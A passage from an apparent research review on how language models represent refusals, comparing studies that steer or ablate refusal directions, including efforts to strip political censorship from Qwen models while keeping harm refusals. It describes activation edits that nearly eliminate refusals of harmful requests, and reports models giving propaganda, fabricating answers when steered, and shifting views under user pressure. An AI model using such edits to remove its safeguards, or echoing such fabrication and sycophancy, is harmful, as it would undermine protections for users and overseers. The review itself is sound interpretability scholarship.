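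However, the 0.42 combines two quite different sets of values. For two of the seven safety directions, those from WildGuardMix and XSTest, the harmful and benign prompts came from the same benchmark, and their average cosine with the four harmless kinds is 0.18. The other five, like the directions for the four harmless kinds, were computed by subtracting benign WildGuardMix prompts from prompts from a different benchmark, and their average is 0.51. CoCoNot's own safety prompts have the highest average, 0.64. So a good part of the typical 0.4 to 0.6 may reflect the difference between benchmarks, and the directions without that problem overlap about as much as Itai and colleagues found. Joad and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by noting that CoCoNot's safety direction still groups with the other safety directions and not with the rest of CoCoNot, which suggests that both the reason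 for refusing and the source of the prompts shape these directions.

Itai and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, because their pairs match closely within each reason but the type of prompt differs between reasons. The ambiguous and unanswerable prompts are trivia questions, while the harmful ones are instructions. The low cosines could therefore understate what the reasons share when the topic is the same. Itai and colleagues also compared directions from different layers (20 for ambiguity, 19 for missing knowledge and 17 for harm), which could lower the cosines further because a model can encode one property along somewhat different directions at different layers. Son and colleagues instead report the highest cosine over all layers, although they found that it stayed high after the peak.

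Differences between models seem to matter less. Son and colleagues' results were stable across eight models, including newer ones from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their study and Joad and colleagues' both included Gemma 2 9B. We can't be sure, because nobody has run one team's prompts through another team's procedure.

An appendix result from Joad and colleagues may be better evidence about a general "decline" direction than any of these cosines. Their main directions contrast harmful prompts that Gemma refused with benign prompts that it answered, so harm and refusal vary together. They also computed a direction from benign prompts alone, contrasting those the model wrongly refused with those it answered. If a single direction for declining dominated, this direction should align well with the main ones, but the average cosine was about 0.10. It rose to 0.39 against a reference direction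 from XSTest, and the benign-only direction was less stable than the others, so the exact overlap is uncertain. Still, they concluded that their main direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a generic refusal axis. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. However, Zhao and colleagues also found that just before the answer, activations group by whether the model is about to refuse, and Joad and colleagues took their activations at about that point.

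### Probes, layers and latents

Son and colleagues trained one probe to separate harm questions from their controls and another to separate knowledge questions from theirs, then tested each probe on the other set. The harm probe correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions and controls, about the same accuracy as on the harm questions and controls. But the knowledge probe correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the harm questions and controls, where guessing would give 50%. This gap appeared in all eight models, from early layers onwards, and did not depend on the order of the extra training.

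They interpret this as evidence that refusals of harmful requests consist mostly of a shared component, while refusals for missing knowledge also have a component of their own. A simpler explanation is that the probes detect features of the prompts. A knowledge probe can reach 95% to 96% accuracy on its own questions by detecting invented names, which the harm questions don't contain. A harm probe may learn to detect sensitive requests, and the knowledge questions are mostly sensitive requests about invented targets. Both explanations predict the same asymmetry, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off. A probe that ranked the harm questions correctly could still score badly if their activations were shifted overall. A measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off would have shown whether this happened.

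Son and colleagues propose that models "commit-then-specify", meaning that the decision to decline forms first and the reason for it is settled later. They base this on the layers at which the two directions are similar. The directions are most alike a quarter to halfway through the network and separate in the last layers, as do the words they favour. The part they share favours "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", while the difference between them separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

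This order is plausible, but the evidence for it is rather weak. The last layers prepare the next words, so their activations will differ between a refusal on privacy grounds and a refusal over a character the model can't find, regardless of when the reason was determined. Son and colleagues also measured the separation without adjusting for the length of the directions, and activations usually grow from layer to layer, so any difference would look larger in later layers. They repeated the measurement with reference directions from other layers and still found the separation concentrated in the last layers. But earlier layers must carry some sign of why a question is a problem, such as an unfamiliar name, and the asymmetry between their probes was already present in the early layers.

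Joad and colleagues looked instead for shared sparse-autoencoder latents and found the small common core described earlier. To measure its size, they listed the 1,000 latents most associated with refusal at a given layer for each of the eleven kinds. They report that 878 to 893 latents appear in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. This is inconsistent with their other counts, because at each layer some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 latents, and all eleven lists can't share more than any two of them do. The smaller figures are still high, but they are hard to interpret because Joad and colleagues don't report a comparison, such as the overlap between lists for two behaviours unrelated to refusing.

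Comparing latents also gives a different result from comparing directions about which kinds of refusal are most related. The direction from CoCoNot's safety prompts has the highest average cosine similarity with the other directions, but the list of latents for those prompts overlaps least with the other lists at all three layers examined, so at least one of these measures is a poor guide to shared mechanisms.

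### Adding a direction

Joad and colleagues claim that all eleven directions act like a single control knob when used for steering. They tested this on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma, steering with any of the directions at a strength of α = 100 made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones. Results were similar in Llama and Qwen at the strengths used for those models, except that the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen.

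A model that refuses nearly everything can't reveal differences between the vectors that made it do so. The results for weaker steering, which are in the appendix, look different. The table gives the share of benign prompts that Gemma refused at each strength:

| Directions | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safety and policy directions | 21–29% | 56–82% | 96–100% | 98–100% |
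| Four harmless CoCoNot directions | 20–24% | 38–40% | 47–71% | 88–97% |

At α = 30 and α = 60 the ranges don't overlap. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that their curves become nearly identical only at high strength and can be told apart at moderate strength, but they maintain that the shared trade-off holds over the whole range. The table supports the weaker claim that all these directions push towards refusal and the harmless kinds push about half as hard. This is roughly what one would expect if the push came only from the component that the harmless kinds share with the safety directions, since a cosine of 0.42 would require about 2.4 times the strength for the same effect.

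These appendix figures are also lower than expected. The unsteered model should refuse 50% of the benign prompts, yet with a small push towards refusal it refuses only 20% to 29%. In the corresponding Llama results, the unsteered rate is 26%. Either the prompts aren't the balanced set that Joad and colleagues describe, or some other setting changed. The comparison between directions at a given strength should still hold, because all eleven were tested on the same prompts.

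Son and colleagues added their knowledge and harm directions while models answered the control questions. Adding either direction generally raised refusals on both kinds of control, strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma. This shows that the directions affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. The two directions have a cosine of about 0.75, so adding one at strength 20 also adds 15 along the other. Son and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, and did not test whether subtracting either direction stops refusals.

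Steering along different directions also changes the reasons a model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues used a language model to classify the refusals of 25 harmful prompts under each direction. When steered along the humanizing or unsupported-request direction, Gemma cited its own limits in every refusal, while under most directions derived from harmful prompts it cited harm. The effect was weaker in other models. Under the humanizing direction, safety was still the most common reason in Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%).

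Topic could explain some of this, since the prompts behind each direction differ in topic as well as in the kind of refusal they invite. Joad and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts to invite another kind of refusal while keeping the topic, then rebuilt the directions. When they converted safety prompts to capability prompts, the number of refusals giving the new reason rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. In the other five conversions, it changed by at most 7. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The safety-to-capability result supports this, but the other five give it little support.

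### Removing a direction

Ablation is a stricter test, but two of Joad and colleagues' ablation experiments appear to conflict. In one, described in the first section, ablating "a single safety-derived refusal direction" in Gemma nearly ended refusals of most safety and policy prompts but left 34% to 45% of refusals of the four harmless kinds of prompt. In the other, they ablated each of the eleven directions and counted how many previously refused prompts the model then stopped refusing. Ablating the WildGuardMix direction, the general safety direction among the eleven, stopped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma.

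The direction in the first experiment must therefore be a different one. The likeliest candidate is a direction that Joad and colleagues built from a curated set of 32 harmful and 32 benign WildGuardMix prompts, which removed nearly all of Gemma's refusals of safety and policy prompts. Their full results split the refusals into safety and policy ones and those of the four harmless kinds, and show how much the choice of prompts mattered:

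| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety direction from WildGuardMix | 8% / 23% | 8% / 24% | 3% / 0% |
| Curated WildGuardMix prompts | 92% / 76% | 65% / 53% | 96% / 25% |
| Mix of all eleven kinds (average of five) | 37% / 31% | 30% / 52% | 57% / 16% |

(In each cell, the first figure is the share of safety and policy refusals that ablation removed, and the second is the share for the four harmless kinds.)

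The top row is weak evidence about whether refusals share a mechanism, because a direction that fails to remove the refusals it was built from can't be expected to remove others. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3 8B with a direction of the same general type, so the problem is probably how Joad and colleagues built most of their directions. Joad and colleagues don't explain why two sets of prompts from one benchmark gave such different results.

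The middle row is the informative one because its direction came entirely from harmful and benign prompts, with no ambiguous, incomplete or humanizing requests. In Qwen, it removed three-quarters of the refusals of those harmless kinds of request, which is good evidence that the different refusals share something in that model. In Gemma, it removed a quarter. The Llama figure is less reliable because the appendix gives conflicting accounts of whether Llama itself had refused all the test prompts. If it hadn't, some of the refusals counted as removed never happened.

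Joad and colleagues base their conclusion about a shared core on figures that their appendix lists for other directions. In their main results, ablating a mixed-source direction, which they describe as built in rotation from all eleven kinds of refusal, removes 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. In the appendix, the Qwen figure belongs to the curated WildGuardMix direction, which isn't mixed. The Llama and Gemma figures belong to a recipe that selects short questions the model had refused crisply, and each is the best of five attempts. The actual rotation removed on average 35.0% of refusals in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma.

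Even if the mixed direction had worked as described, it would be weak evidence for a shared component. The average of two perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so ablating it weakens both even if they are unrelated. The transfer from harm-only prompts in Qwen is better evidence, although it comes from one model.

The first experiment's result is also less uniform outside Gemma. In Llama, ablation left 43% of refusals in place for CoCoNot's harmful requests but only 11% for its incomplete requests, the reverse of what one would expect if refusals for harm and refusals for other reasons had separate mechanisms. Joad and colleagues tested all three models on prompts that Gemma had refused, and the other two may not have refused all of them before ablation.

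Itai and colleagues subtracted directions instead of ablating them, moving the activations 16 units against each direction. Subtracting the harm direction lowered abstention on harmful requests, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions, and subtracting the missing-knowledge direction also affected all three. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on unanswerable questions but barely changed refusals of harmful requests. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect, but Itai and colleagues ran that control only once, and directions of equal length may not disrupt the model equally.

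In one example of the cross-effects, Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction and the model fabricated an answer about a film. Asked who plays Susie Trenton in *When We First Met*, the unsteered model reasoned that it didn't recall such a character. The steered model reasoned that she was one of the main characters and named an invented actress. The edit changed the reasoning the model wrote before answering as well as its willingness to answer. The direction may affect how the model judges its own knowledge, or a model already pushed towards answering may write reasoning that supports an answer.

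Simple arithmetic may partly explain how directions with a cosine of 0.19 affect each other's behaviour. Moving the activations 16 units against the harm direction also moves them 16 × 0.19, or about 3 units, against the missing-knowledge direction, and Itai and colleagues report noticeable effects from pushes this small. Later layers may also play a part. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors with cosines as low as 0.10 acted through largely the same circuits, although all of those vectors concerned harm.

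The asymmetry for ambiguity may also have a simpler explanation. Qwen3 refused every harmful request before steering, and from the middle layers onwards the gap between harmful and harmless activations was much larger than the gaps for the other two reasons. Steering by the same 16 units may therefore be too weak to overcome a harm refusal. Itai and colleagues link the asymmetry to the cosines between the directions, which are lowest for ambiguity and harm (0.09). Both explanations could be partly right.

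*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible mechanism for the missing-knowledge case. As Itai and colleagues summarise it, the paper traced a circuit that makes a model decline by default. Features that indicate a familiar person or thing suppress this circuit, and the model then answers. When the suppression happens by mistake, the model makes something up. Interventions on the circuit could produce both refusals and fabrications. The Susie Trenton example looks similar, but Itai and colleagues did not trace a circuit, so it remains a guess that their harm direction affects the same one. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) also compares harm refusals with abstention for missing knowledge and steers along a direction for each, but it doesn't include ambiguity.

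### Which kinds come closest to withholding an opinion?

Humanizing requests are the closest of all the kinds in these studies to requests for an opinion. Under the humanizing direction, Gemma refused to explain how to rob an old woman partly on the grounds that it isn't a person and has no feelings or thoughts. A model that says it has no political views because it is an AI gives much the same reason. The language model that described Joad and colleagues' latents labelled one of the most widely shared "Embodied self-history and preferences", which hints at the same connection. But it described the latents specific to humanizing prompts in terms of stock tips and exact predictions, so the category is a mixture. Joad and colleagues don't report how many of their 66 humanizing prompts, or of their 59 indeterminate ones, ask the model for a view. Politics and law appear as a topic in all eleven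 kinds, but that doesn't show how many prompts ask for a view.

If opinion-withholding resembles humanizing refusals, its direction should differ somewhat from that of harm refusals. In Gemma, the humanizing direction has a cosine of 0.23 with the general safety direction and 0.68 with the indeterminate one. Ablating a safety direction left 40% to 47% of humanizing refusals in place in all three models, though, again, the prompts were ones Gemma had refused. If the resemblance holds, an edit that removes harm refusals would remove only some refusals to give an opinion, and how many would depend on the model.

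Moral questions may be closer to another kind of request, unqualified professional advice. Someone who asks whether to lie to a dying father wants advice on a personal decision, and a model may avoid a verdict for the same reason it avoids giving legal advice. In Gemma, the advice direction lies between the two groups, with cosines of 0.51 to 0.81 with most safety directions and 0.47 to 0.67 with the four harmless kinds. The link between moral questions and advice rests on their resemblance, since Joad and colleagues took their advice prompts from a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse.

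Ambiguity is a third candidate, since neither an ambiguous question nor a question about what the voting age should be has a single right answer. However, more detail can resolve an ambiguous question, as when a user gives the year of the *Casino Royale* they mean, but it can't settle the voting age. The default circuit for unfamiliar subjects is a poor candidate by comparison. Models are trained on a lot of text about the voting age, so their features for familiar subjects should switch that circuit off.

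All of these comparisons concern answers that openly decline. Joad and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with three human annotators on 96% of the answers where the humans were unanimous. The humans disagreed on about 11% of answers, in which the model asked for clarification, corrected the question's premise, or stated a limitation and then helped anyway. A balanced answer about the voting age does none of these things, and the judge would most likely count it as compliance.

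## Can political refusals be removed without weakening refusals of harmful requests?

Several Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) refuse both harmful requests and many questions about Chinese politics. If both kinds of refusal depended on one mechanism, an edit that removed the political refusals would also remove the others. Researchers have tried such edits, mostly on Alibaba's Qwen models. One attempt left refusals of harmful requests almost intact, but most weakened them to some degree.

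### Refusals, official lines and balanced answers

A model that refuses to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 withholds facts, while a model that declines to say whether the voting age should drop to 16 withholds only an opinion. The two refusals can use the same words but may have quite different causes.

Chinese models also often respond with an official line. In one example, Qwen3-Next 80B wrote that online management in China promotes a healthy, positive environment and that public discourse there remains vibrant. The model writes at length on the subject and takes the government's side, so the response is neither a refusal nor opinion-withholding.

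In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) call explicit political refusals hard censorship, and selective framing or omission soft censorship. They study only hard censorship, which leaves out much of what Chinese models do. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), an audit of four Chinese models, found that 23% of political answers in Chinese were deflections, such as sending the user to official channels or qualifying heavily, compared with 2% in English.

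Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had people review 128 Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions from four models. Qwen 2.5 7B refused none of its 32 questions and answered 94% with propaganda. GLM-4 9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 12% and answered 88% accurately. A benchmark that counted only refusals would rate Qwen as more open than GLM-4.

Frank also found that Qwen3 8B refused 25% of 16 Chinese-language prompts, while two Qwen3.5 models released ten months later refused none. The newer models scored the maximum of 5 on a scale of official framing, up from 4.83. This trend is only suggestive, because the test used only 16 prompts and an automatic judge gave the scores. On a related task, the same judge marked 45% of answers as evasive, while a human marked 16%.

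### Removing the political refusals

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to remove political refusals from three Qwen models by extending a method from Cyberey and Evans (2025), *Steering the CensorShip*. They used a separate language model to judge each answer, instructing it to count official lines, feigned ignorance and extreme vagueness as refusals, but an even-handed account of the abortion debate as a proper answer. They then built a vector by contrasting prompts that the model refused, in this broad sense, with prompts that it answered, and steered against it. The vector therefore separates refusals and official lines from informative answers, including balanced ones, so a drop in measured refusals may partly be a drop in official lines.

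They compared the plain difference in means with versions that add one or both of two refinements. Weighting gives more influence to prompts that the model refused or answered consistently, and measures activations from a neutral midpoint. The ridge correction replaces the difference Δ with

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations on answered prompts, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The correction shrinks Δ along any direction in which answered prompts vary a lot, so differences due to topic or length should count for less. For example, if Δ = (1, 1) and the variances along the two axes are 4 and 1, the corrected vector points along (0.25, 1).

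Before steering, Qwen3-Next 80B refused 92.35% of 340 sensitive political prompts and 99 of 100 harmful ones. With both refinements and a broad set of prompts behind the vector, steering cut political refusals to 23.82% and left refusals of harmful prompts at 99%. With the plain difference in means and only China-related prompts, it cut political refusals to 33.24%, but refusals of harmful prompts fell to 81%. The full set of results for the 80B model is:

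| Vector | China-related prompts | Broad set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | 33% / 81% | 59% / 92% |
| Ridge correction | 27% / 82% | 67% / 87% |
| Weighting | 55% / 91% | 34% / 84% |
| Weighting and ridge correction | 47% / 90% | 24% / 99% |

(In each cell, the first figure is the share of political prompts refused after steering, and the second is the share of harmful prompts refused.)

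García-Ferrero and colleagues count a 23.82% refusal rate on political prompts as full removal. They consider 30% to 40% a reasonable target because some of these prompts incite insurrection or other acts with severe legal consequences.

The clean result comes from one of eight vectors, and the other seven lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 7 to 18 points. An automatic search set each vector's strength without using harmful prompts, which makes the result more credible. But García-Ferrero and colleagues identified the best vector using the same 100 harmful prompts that they cite as evidence for their claim, so testing it on a second set would be a useful check.

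The vectors from China-related prompts are more informative about shared mechanisms. They came from sensitive and general questions about China, yet each weakened refusals of harmful prompts by 8 to 18 points. This suggests that political refusals and harm refusals share something even in the 80B model. Alternatively, some of the political prompts may themselves be harmful, which would put a harm component into the vector. Or any intervention of this size might make the model refuse less, and the published comparisons include no random vectors to test this.

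The political results may also be somewhat inflated. Cyberey and Evans note that the test prompts come from a collection in which many similar prompts were generated automatically from hand-written seeds. The broad set used to build the best vector includes 918 prompts from the same collection, so the vector may work less well on political questions written in a different style.

A lower refusal rate doesn't mean the answers are true, and García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. Their showcase answer about Tiananmen gives a detailed chronology but lists the dissident Chen Ziming among the notable victims of the crackdown, although he went to prison after the protests and died in 2014.

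### Does model size explain the difference?

García-Ferrero and colleagues applied the best method to two models with 4 billion parameters, and both lost many more refusals of harmful prompts:

| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Refusals of harmful prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B, without reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

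They believe the 80B model can distinguish kinds of refusal internally, while the smaller models represent them similarly. Consistent with this, the smaller models lost more refusals of harmful prompts than the 80B model did, even though their political refusals fell less.

In the paper's own results, model size does not fully explain how much steering weakens refusals of harmful prompts. After steering, the 80B model refused between 81% and 99% of harmful prompts, depending on the method and data. Its largest loss was 18 points, close to the 20 points that the 4B reasoning model lost. The two 4B models ended 23 points apart, and they differ in whether they reason in writing before answering.

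Unlike both small models, the 80B model is also a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. It has 3 billion active parameters (the "A3B" in its full name), so by that measure it is slightly smaller than the 4B models. The automatic search also chose a different strength and number of layers for each model. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried only one of the eight combinations on the small models, so another might have preserved more of those models' harm refusals. Testing the size explanation would require running every method on models of several sizes with the same design.

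### Were harmful prompts in the data behind the vector?

How to interpret the 99% figure depends on whether harmful prompts were used to build the vector and, if so, in which class. García-Ferrero and colleagues say they merged their broad set with the data from Cyberey and Evans, which includes four collections of harmful requests. But the total they report after merging is 5,209 prompts, exactly the sum of the 1,497 political and 3,712 answered prompts they had before. They don't state which class the harmful prompts joined.

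If the data contained no harmful prompts, the vector contrasts political refusals with ordinary answers, and the 99% figure would be good evidence that the 80B model represents political refusals and refusals of harmful requests at least partly separately. If the refused prompts included harmful ones, as the judge's labels would imply, the vector should have pointed more towards refusal in general, and the 99% figure would be even more surprising.

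The third possibility is that harmful prompts were grouped with the answered ones. The vector would then contrast political refusals with harm refusals, so the method itself would protect the harm refusals. The ridge correction would protect them further, because it shrinks the vector along directions in which that class varies, and a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts varies a lot in harmfulness. This is probably the least likely case, since the definition of that class covers prompts that the model answered. It also wouldn't explain why the same method failed to protect harm refusals in the 4B models.

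The published counts don't resolve the matter because the listed parts of the answered class add up to 4,062, but the stated total is 3,712. Releasing the list of prompts with their labels would resolve it.

### Detecting a topic and deciding how to answer

Frank compared political and safety directions directly, and his results make size look like an even weaker explanation. He computed the political direction from 24 sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls, and the safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. He tested Qwen3 8B, a 7B DeepSeek model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Yi 1.5 9B, which have about 4 to 9 billion parameters. In all four models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between −0.14 and 0.07 at every depth he reports, so ablating one would leave the other almost intact.

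GLM-4 9B was the exception, with a cosine of 0.93 in the early layers that fell to about zero in the late ones. When Frank replaced the political prompts with a broader set, the early value dropped to 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The number of prompts also matters. Yi's cosine was 0.83 in an earlier estimate from only eight safety pairs, but 0.06 with 120 pairs.

However, Frank's political direction may not represent refusal. He subtracted activations on neutral prompts from activations on sensitive ones, whether or not the model refused them, and Yi answered every sensitive prompt in English. In Yi, then, the direction can only represent the political topic. It isn't surprising that the directions for Chinese politics and harmfulness differ. Frank distinguishes detecting a topic from routing, the learned step that maps a detected topic to a refusal, an official line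 or a factual answer. Two topics could have perpendicular detection directions and still go through the same routing.

Ablation tests routing more directly, but most of Frank's ablation results rest on little data. He reports that ablating the political direction eliminated political refusals in every model he tested, but the unedited GLM, Phi and DeepSeek models refused only 5, 3 and 2 of 48 prompts. In DeepSeek, ablating one unrelated control direction changed the count by two, as much as ablating the political direction did. Human coders judged 15 of 32 answers from these three models accurate before political ablation and 17 after.

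Qwen3 8B refused more often, and ablating its political direction stopped the refusals but damaged its knowledge. In 39% of the coded answers, the model described a different event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. This fits the idea that the direction encodes the topic as well as the decision to withhold.

Frank also reports that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3 8B removes political censorship, although that direction is nearly perpendicular to the political one. If so, political refusals in that model depend on the harm-refusal mechanism at some later stage. But his coded answers don't fit the claim that censorship was removed. Under safety ablation, 35% of 48 answers were still refusals, 23% were evasive, and none was fully accurate. Those figures pool several ablation strengths, including weak ones that may have had little effect. Frank presents the shared mechanism only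 as a hypothesis.

He also takes his ablation results as evidence that editing the political direction leaves safety behaviour intact, but he coded only answers to political prompts. García-Ferrero and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence on whether political refusals can be removed selectively.

In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that do the routing. In three models he found a "gate", an attention head in the middle layers that helps start the routing, and later heads that amplify the push towards refusal. When he removed the gate, five of six later heads in Qwen3 8B favoured refusal words less, as did three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma 2 2B.

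The gate has only a small effect by itself. Removing it in Phi left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while intervening on ten attention heads spread across the layers left 8 of 33.

This similar layout doesn't show that political and harm refusals share components. Frank apparently used political prompts in Qwen and harmful ones in Phi and Gemma, so he never compared the two within one model. Qwen was also poorly suited to studying political refusals, because it refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts and refused consistently only on Tiananmen.

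Yadav and colleagues matched 150 politically sensitive prompts with 150 harmful prompts about non-political taboos to keep harm roughly constant. They erased from the model's representations whatever linearly separated the two sets. If refusals then fall, they attribute the drop to politics. This contrast suits the question better than one between refused and answered prompts, because both sets give the model some reason to refuse. However, it tests whether politics causes refusals, and an edit that passed this test could still weaken refusals of harmful requests in general.

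### A separate sign of political censorship in reasoning models

Cyberey and Evans found behavioural evidence that political and harm refusals take different routes. They studied three Qwen 2.5 models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its reasoning model R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. On politically sensitive prompts they often left the reasoning section empty, which Cyberey and Evans call thought suppression. The table compares 513 harmful prompts with 1,455 sensitive ones:

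| Model | Refusal phrases, harmful / sensitive | Empty reasoning, harmful / sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7% / 25% | 2% / 60% |
| 7B | 23% / 32% | 5% / 75% |
| 32B | 26% / 44% | 3% / 75% |

In each model, at least 95% of the refusals of sensitive prompts came with empty reasoning, compared with 10% to 19% of the refusals of harmful prompts. On a third or more of the sensitive prompts, the models skipped their reasoning but used no refusal phrase, and many of these answers followed the government's position. Skipped reasoning therefore precedes both refusals and answers that follow the government's position on political topics, which supports treating the two together, as García-Ferrero and colleagues' judge did.

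Cyberey and Evans then built a vector for thought suppression in the 7B model, based on whether the model was about to end its reasoning immediately. Sensitive prompts scored highest along this vector, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Steering against the vector restored the reasoning, and the model discussed topics it had previously refused. Their main results for this vector are next-word probabilities and sample answers, so they don't show whether the steered model still refused harmful requests.

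They had earlier built a more conventional vector from harmful and harmless prompts in eight chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering against it cut the average probability of refusing harmful prompts from 0.66–0.97 to 0.02–0.16. Steering towards it raised refusals of ordinary instructions to 0.47–1.00. They tested this vector on harmful and harmless requests, but not on Chinese political questions. Only Frank tested whether removing harm refusals also removes political ones, by ablating the safety direction, and the results conflict.

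### From censored facts to withheld opinions

García-Ferrero and colleagues came closest to testing opinion-withholding when they used the same vector in the opposite direction, to steer the 80B model towards refusal on prompts about world politics. Some prompts asked for a judgement, such as whether the EU would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen as its president, and a model that declines to answer these withholds an opinion. Others were closer to questions of fact, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing.

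Steering raised refusals of these prompts from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on 100 general prompts. It raised refusals of these prompts to as much as 72% with a modest rise in refusals of general prompts. Trying to reach 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too.

A vector built largely from refusals about China therefore affects questions about Europe. It might represent caution about politics in general, or it might represent refusal in general, with political prompts starting to be refused earlier because the model already refused a quarter of them. Comparing them with non-political prompts that the model already refuses a quarter of the time would help to separate these explanations.

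It would also help to know whether steering away from refusal lowers the 25%, but García-Ferrero and colleagues don't report this for these prompts. That result still wouldn't cover cases where a model withholds its opinion by giving a balanced answer, because their judge counts a balanced answer as a proper one. If steering replaced an official line with a survey of both sides, they would record a success even though the model still gave no view of its own.

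In one of Cyberey and Evans's examples, the 7B model was asked about Taiwan's independence and at first gave the One-China position. With moderate steering against thought suppression, it acknowledged the complexity of the issue, and with stronger steering it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. The balanced answer appeared between two committed ones, which suggests that balance is not simply a mild refusal, although this is only one question put to one model.

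These results carry over only weakly to the political caution of Western assistants. Frank compared how 38 models treat sensitive questions about China and parallel questions about Western countries or events. Four models showed gaps of more than 20 points, and only one of them, Amazon's Nova, was Western. The GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models he tested showed little or no gap.

One Western model, Microsoft's Phi-4, did refuse provocative statements, such as a claim that Xi Jinping is an authoritarian dictator, but not neutral questions about the same subjects. The Chinese models that refused did so by topic, even when the question was neutral. An edit that stops a model from avoiding a topic may therefore have little effect on a model that refuses because of tone, or on one that discusses the topic freely but won't take a side.

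## What happens inside a model that answers political questions with balance instead of a view?

Most assistants that withhold their political views do so without refusing. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, ranging from abortion and a wealth tax to homeopathy and free will. Another language model played the user. In direct conversations, it asked for the assistant's opinion and pressed harder over five turns. In indirect conversations, it argued about the topic without asking for an opinion. A third model labelled the assistant's last answer as agreeing with a given claim, disagreeing with it, neutral or refusing. An answer counted as neutral if it engaged with both sides and endorsed neither.

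Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of its direct conversations. The next highest rates were 8.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash. When the user argued instead of asking, no model refused in more than about 1% of conversations.

These rates may understate how often assistants refuse a plain political question. Nogueira and colleagues labelled only the fifth answer, after the most forceful question, and only 15 of the 38 topics concern politics or values. Six others are matters of scientific consensus, such as the shape of the Earth, which assistants have little reason to avoid. Still, if all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals were on the 15 political topics, its refusal rate there would be 22%. Llama 4 Maverick did concentrate some of its refusals on politics, refusing all three simulated users on cannabis, on Jair Bolsonaro's record as president of Brazil,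 and on whether his rival Lula is corrupt.

Nogueira and colleagues also labelled every turn in about 300 of the conversations. The most common changes between turns were from neutral to agreeing (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreeing (63 cases). When an undecided user kept asking directly, 96% of the answers took a side by the fourth turn. So these assistants usually start with balance but can be pressed into taking a side. Much of the change was toward the side the user argued for, so a view given under pressure may not be one the model had beforehand.

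### A partisan direction before and after chat training

To find out how chat training produces balanced answers, Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version. The comparison uses a direction from Tam's earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). For that paper, Tam fed the chat model 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. The probe's weight vector w is the partisan direction, and the partisan score of an activation x is

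s = x·w

Positive scores are on the Republican side. The difference in means between the parties' tweets separated them much less well (71.5% by the same measure), so w depends on the probe having learned to ignore other differences between tweets.

In the later paper, Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Some were political ("Abortion access in America should be..."), while others concerned history, science or everyday matters such as how to cook a steak. Tam then computed the partisan score of each prompt at layer 18:

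| Text | Model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by Democrats | Chat | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Tweets by Republicans | Chat | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| 84 prompts | Base | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| 84 prompts | Chat | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The spread of the scores was more than three times as large in the base model as in the chat model, and their answers differed too. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. The chat model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments for and against. Tam reports that the chat model answered all 84 prompts without taking a partisan side.

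Tam next looked for recognisable political content by training a sparse autoencoder on the tweets' activations at layer 18. Tam ranked its 32,768 latents by how much each helped to predict party, then read the 30 tweets that most activated each of the top latents. Five had clear political themes, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on the Biden administration. These five latents fired on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the chat model.

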